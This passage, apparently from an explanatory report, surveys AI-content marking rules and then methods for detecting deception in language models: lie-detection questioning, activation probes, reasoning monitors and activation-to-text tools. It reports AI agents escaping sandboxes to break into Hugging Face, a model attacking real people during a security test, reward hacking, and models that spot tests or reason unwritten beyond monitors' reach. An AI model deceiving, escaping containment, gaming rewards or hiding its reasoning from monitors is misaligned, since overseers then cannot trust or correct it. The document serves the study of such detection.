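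European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The number is a poor guide to coverage because it also includes organisations such as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI are not on the list. They must still obey the law and persuade regulators that their own methods are adequate.

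The European rules have two large gaps. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) confirm that private individuals do not have to label deepfakes they post on social media for personal reasons, though other laws may apply. Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no marking duties under the AI Act, and the Commission can only "strongly" encourage them to keep the marks. Output from a fully compliant generator could therefore still reach viewers with no visible sign of its origin.

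China requires much more of platforms. Its rules require a visible label for viewers and a hidden one in the file's metadata. If a platform finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the uploader has declared AI use, it marks the content as possibly generated. If it finds only other traces of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected. Platforms can therefore still label content after someone strips the metadata. But a "suspected" label can depend on passive detection, so platforms will sometimes apply it to genuine work. The rules leave punishment to existing laws.

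California's act requires large providers to offer a free detector and to embed a hidden disclosure giving the company's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. A 2025 amendment delayed these requirements from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added others. From 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data, show users what they find and not knowingly remove it. From 2028, manufacturers must offer signing on new cameras and phones.

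The fines look too small to worry the biggest companies. A provider that broke one requirement for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million. Under the European rules, by contrast, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (The Atlantic, May 2023) that governments should treat fake people like fake money and punish both those who make them and those who pass them on. He was thinking mainly of AI systems that pass as human in conversation.

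Dennett modelled his proposal on the pattern on banknotes that copiers recognise. AI companies would put marks on their output that were almost impossible to remove, and phones, computers and televisions would detect the marks and interrupt with a warning. Anyone who disabled a mark, or passed on material that had lost one, would face severe penalties. AI companies would be liable for misuse of their products, and Dennett thought it would be reassuring if their executives risked life in prison.

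Part of this is now law in a milder form. Article 50 requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine unless it is obvious. Orrick notes that AI agents, which act on someone's behalf, must also disclose whom they are acting for. Dennett was right to concentrate on companies, because they are few, easy to find and able to pay. Making them liable also gives their insurers a reason to insist on good marking.

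The comparison with banknotes fails because the two kinds of mark require different people to cooperate. The central bank prints the copy-blocking pattern on genuine notes, so a counterfeiter who scans one has to deal with it. Dennett's marks would go on the fakes, so they depend on the people making the fakes or on whoever built their tools.

Punishing people who pass on unmarked fakes is harder to justify. A person who receives an unmarked video usually can't tell whether it ever had a mark, whereas someone given a doubtful banknote can compare it with a real one. During the Restriction, the Bank of England mostly prosecuted people who had passed forged notes, but forgery continued. A penalty for knowingly removing a mark would be fairer, though prosecutors would have to prove what the person knew.

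If every phone could read a secret-key watermark by itself, attackers could extract the key or test altered fakes until one passed. Phones could instead send material to the watermark's owner for checking, but that would expose private messages. C2PA signatures avoid both problems because phones need only public keys to check them, but the signatures are easy to strip.

### Models that anyone can download

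As Tewari points out, watermarking needs the cooperation of whoever builds the generator. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, or weights, it no longer controls how people run the model. Fernandez and colleagues noted in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that users could remove the watermark from the open image generator Stable Diffusion by disabling a single line of code.

Europe's marking requirement covers open-source AI systems but not bare models that others build into systems. The Commission only encourages the publishers of those models to make marking easier. JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* describes an early proposal to train the mark into a model's weights, so that users couldn't remove it by deleting a line of code. This would stop casual users from removing the mark, but someone with modest skill could train the model further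 until the mark faded.

High coverage could therefore be misleading. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 AI images come from generators that add marks, and the other 50 come from people who chose an unmarked model to deceive others. Coverage would be 95%, but none of the deceivers would be caught. Marks should do better than this in practice, and are worth having, because many people who make fakes are lazy or in a hurry and use whatever tool is closest, as casual counterfeiters did with the office copier.

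California has gone furthest in restricting generators that do not mark their output. Its act requires providers that license their generators to withdraw the licence from anyone who disables the disclosure. From 2027 it also bars websites from knowingly offering downloads of generators that do not add one. This should make these generators less convenient to find, but it does not remove copies that people already have, and sites outside California's reach may ignore it.

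Signing genuine content doesn't have this weakness, because a downloaded model can't produce Canon's signature without a stolen key or a flaw like Nikon's. Getting enough cameras to sign and enough platforms to keep the signatures is slow and expensive, but it doesn't require the cooperation of people who want to deceive.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

A record of where a picture came from can endanger the person who took it. Someone who films police violence may need viewers to believe the footage without the police finding out who recorded it. Time, location and camera details can identify a person even if the record contains no name. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone can also link an anonymous picture to others from that camera.

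Good design can remove much of this risk. Google's Pixel phones use a new key for each picture, so outsiders can't link two pictures through their signatures, though this also makes it harder for them to notice that many doubtful pictures came from one phone. The European code tells companies to leave private information out of the AI-marking data, and IPTC reports that the code encourages them to keep any personal details in a separate part of the file. California forbids its required detectors from displaying personal provenance data.

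Compulsory marking threatens anonymity less than it may appear to, provided the mark identifies only the machine. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets because people have a right to withhold their names. A mark showing that AI made a leaflet's picture doesn't name anybody. But if the mark includes a unique identifier, a provider that keeps logs could use it to identify the customer, and a court or government could demand that information.

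Under China's rules, a user can ask a provider for output without a visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. These records may deter fraud, and they would also help the authorities find the author of an anonymous satire.

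## Detecting when an AI model is deceiving

Detecting deception requires checking whether a model's answer conflicts with the model's own information. A watermark can show that a chatbot wrote the answer, but not whether the answer is a lie. Comparing the answer with an encyclopedia can reveal an error, but the error may be an honest mistake.

A developer checking a model for deception has much more evidence than a teacher who has only an essay to judge. The developer can replay a conversation up to the suspicious answer, ask a different question and compare the replies. It can also record the numbers the model computes while producing each word. Smith and colleagues hold that a model has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps us predict its behaviour. On that view, researchers can look for lies without first deciding whether models have minds.

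### Follow-up questions

One early lie detector, described in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), used only the model's answers. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model got the same question right under an ordinary prompt. They collected more than 20,000 questions on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and translation. Some were about invented facts supplied in the prompt, so gaps in the model's training could not explain a wrong answer.

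They then told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to lie. After it made a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in London, they asked it 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to that claim. Half were about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten were factual, and the other 14 had no clear answer, including one in a made-up language. The researchers reset the conversation after each question so that one reply could not influence the next.

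A simple classifier called logistic regression turned the replies into a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1a_1+\dots+w_{48}a_{48})}}.$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model answered yes to question *i* and 0 if it answered no. Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> and the constant *b*. For example, with only three questions, weights of 2, −1 and 1.5, and a *b* of −1, the answers yes, no, yes would give a 92% chance of a lie, and no, yes, no would give 12%.

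Pacchiardi and colleagues' classifier can detect a lie without access to the correct answer. The only lies it was trained on were ones GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell, but it also worked on other language models, on models trained to lie without being told to, on answers that pandered to a user's mistaken opinion, and on lies told in a simulated sales job. The researchers had not expected it to work so broadly and could not fully explain why it did, which makes it hard to predict when the method would fail. They also did not test it on lies that a model learns to tell as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which developers have more reason to fear than lies they asked for.

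Asking a model whether it lied gives mixed results. When Pacchiardi and colleagues questioned GPT-3.5 about its lies, it stood by them in more than 80% of cases. But Smith and colleagues warn that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, so asking "did you just lie to me" can appear to detect lies very well. A capable model with a reason to deceive would presumably be less likely to admit it. The measured accuracy of any lie detector therefore depends heavily on how researchers got the model to lie.

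Developers still question their models after conversations, though mostly about users' conduct. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation for misuse straight after replying. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes. They are also weak evidence that questioning would expose a model's own lies, since a model that has deceived a user may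 also lie when asked about it.

### Probes on internal activity

As a language model processes text, it represents each token inside the network as long lists of numbers, known as activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in an answer, a linear probe calculates

$$\text{score} = w\cdot h + b,$$

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*. The arithmetic is the same as in the questioning method, with activations in place of the 48 answers. Training uses answers that researchers have labelled honest or deceptive. Once trained, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which has to compute the activations anyway, and nobody has to interrupt the conversation with strange questions.

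A probe can generalise to new lies only if something similar happens inside the model each time it lies. Smith and colleagues compare this with questioning people, which, to the extent that it works, does so because liars tend to be more stressed. Detection would be easiest if a model had an internal signal that was always active when it deceived. A signal that distinguished true statements from false ones, whoever made them, would also be useful. But there may be no common signal. A chess program can keep setting the same kind of trap without representing that trap internally, because it searches through the possibilities afresh for each move. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no single internal cause.

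One common test for probes, used in 2025 by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues among others, casts the model as a stock-trading bot called Alpha. Alpha receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie. The lie has higher stakes than a false answer about the Eiffel Tower, and it serves a purpose. But Smith and colleagues point out that the prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play. A probe that flags Alpha's denial might be detecting either deception by the model or the model writing dialogue for a dishonest trader.

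Cheating may be a better target for probes than lying, because an investigator can often check what an agent did. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit a flaw in how their work is scored instead of doing the task, and the company has built probes to detect it. A probe for cheating may not respond to lies, though an agent that cheats has a motive to lie about it.

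### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. If that text includes a plan to mislead someone, it is about the clearest evidence of deception available. Developers commonly have a second AI model review an agent's actions and reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

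An incident in July 2026 suggests how useful reasoning monitors can be. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight, and it concerns hacking rather than lies. But it is plausible, because the agents wrote down enough for outside investigators to reconstruct much of what happened from about 1,300 transcripts.

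In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought written reasoning was a sound source of labels for the models of the day, because the most sophisticated deception they knew of depended on plans too complicated for a model to carry out without writing them down. That argument has since weakened. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests. The limit for models it had tested before was about six minutes. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2. A written plan to deceive is still strong evidence of deception, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of honesty than it was a year ago.

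Using written reasoning to label examples as deceptive also causes a problem for probes. If every deceptive example in the training set contains sentences about deceiving someone, a probe can score well by recognising those sentences. Its makers can't test whether it detects deception that the model doesn't write about, because they have no examples of it.

A model's written reasoning may also be a poor account of why it acted. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. A reader who believed this reasoning would conclude that the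 attack was an innocent misunderstanding.

Training a model against a detector can make the detector less informative, because the model may learn to change what the detector measures while still deceiving.

### Knowing which examples are lies

Smith and colleagues consider the shortage of reliably labelled examples the main obstacle to progress. Their paper mostly lists cases that look like deception but may not be.

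Smith and colleagues want detectors for the kind of deception a poker player uses when bluffing to make an opponent draw a false conclusion, because a model capable of it could also work out how to defeat ordinary testing. They contrast this with simpler deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, then play in the garden, because whining has opened the door before. A generator trained against a detector, as in Goodfellow's contest, is more like the stick insect, because its pictures fool the detector without the generator deciding to fool anyone.

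An experimenter can distinguish habit from strategy by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model by rewriting its prompt. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Alice would be misled, but the model is probably reacting to the name rather than trying to make her believe anything.

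Role-play is a bigger problem because models do it so readily. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention, with adrenaline in its veins, and assured the president that all the documents were safe. MASK would mark this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because these stage directions suggest that it took the prompt for a writing exercise.

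Smith and colleagues then asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most rated the MASK scenarios much less plausible than a comparison set of prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the job of a prompt's author, Gemini often named AI safety research for MASK prompts and rarely did for the real ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model whether a scene is realistic may itself suggest that it isn't, but the stage directions appeared before they asked any model that question.

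A prompt can also change what a model believes. In an experiment adapted from a 2025 set of lie-detection tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini might label its claim a lie, but the model may have accepted what it was told.

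In another test from that set, the prompt states that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help the user build a weapon, and instructs the model to reply with a single letter. A model that knows the answer but picks a wrong one appears to be telling a deliberate and even admirable lie. In an early version of the test, Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user. That explanation would defeat the lie, so Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to reply with a letter. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the test less heavy-handed, and other models may respond to it differently.

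These ambiguities can make a worse detector look better. Let *d* be the share of real deception that a detector catches, *a* the share of role-play that it flags, and *r* the share of supposedly deceptive test examples that are really role-play. The detection rate that researchers measure is

$$(1-r)\,d + r\,a.$$

Suppose *r*, the share of examples labelled deceptive that are actually role-play, is 30%. A perfect detector, which catches all real deception and ignores role-play, scores 70%. A detector that catches only 60% of real deception but flags all role-play scores 72%. If all the examples are role-play, the score doesn't measure how well a detector catches real deception. Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that the models of 2025 did not deceive strategically in natural settings at all, in which case there were no suitable examples to collect.

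### Ways around the labelling problem

One response is to look for lies instead of strategic deception, since it is much easier to get a model to say something it believes is false. Smith and colleagues see value in this, but role-play and changed beliefs cause the same confusion. A lie detector would also miss a model that misled people with carefully chosen true statements. Follow-up questions could help, because a model asked directly about what it left out must either admit the omission or lie about it.

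Researchers can also try to plant a belief in a model, so that they know what it believes. They write documents that treat an invented fact as true and train the model on them. This works for some facts and fails for others, especially implausible ones. To find out whether it worked, researchers have to ask the model, but they can't rely on its answer if they have also trained it to conceal the belief. A better check is to plant a belief that affects other behaviour. One team trained models to hold a belief about the user's gender without revealing it, and the belief still influenced the models' answers on other subjects.

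Agents offer more evidence than chatbots because they act as well as talk. The most convincing evidence of deception in people is an action that contradicts what they claim to believe. Järviniemi and colleagues found something similar in simulations, where Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations in which it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. That is harder to dismiss as role-play than a speech to an imaginary president, but it doesn't prove that the model was lying when it reasoned that its targets were simulated, since a model's beliefs can vary between prompts far more than a person's do. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend treating harmful behaviour as a failure even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated.

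Probes trained on simple, instructed lies may also recognise strategic ones, just as the questioning method carried over to unfamiliar kinds of lie. Smith and colleagues do not rule this out, but they object that nobody can currently test it. A developer would need good evidence before delaying a product because of a probe, particularly if the model had done nothing visibly wrong.

### Models that notice the test

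Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

Suppose a model deceives people in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96% of tests, it will deceive in only 0.4% of all tests, and its developer will underestimate the rate of deception by a factor of 25. Test recognition also makes detectors worse, because the few deceptive answers found in tests may come mainly from scenarios the model regards as fiction.

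That is close to a worst case. A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. Anthropic tried to measure more directly whether awareness of the test changes behaviour, by having an AI investigator examine the model's internal activity during audits. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge model found that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. The forum writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that is more careful in tests and one that plays along with an obviously artificial scenario could both get a high score, but their test results would need to be corrected in opposite directions.

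### Turning activations into text

Test awareness that a model never puts into words is one reason developers want to look inside it. A deception probe gives only a score for the property its makers chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more flexible tool, which Anthropic built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, *V*, learns to turn a list of activations *h* into a written description. The second copy, *R*, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training adjusts both to make

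$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert$$

as small as possible. A vague description leaves *R* with little to go on, so *V* has to include more of the information that was in the activations. Nobody has to label any examples as honest or deceptive, which avoids part of the problem that Smith and colleagues describe.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. AI agents with the tool were also better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a sentence could help *R* recover the numbers and still mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

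Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because models may be doing more of their thinking without writing it down. The team has put much effort into investigating recent incidents, and understanding these often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. It has also shifted from trying to explain everything a model does to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

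Only people with access to a model can look inside it. As far as Henry could tell from the published reports on the Hugging Face break-in, nobody examined the agents' internal activity during the incident or afterwards. METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated on site, could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.
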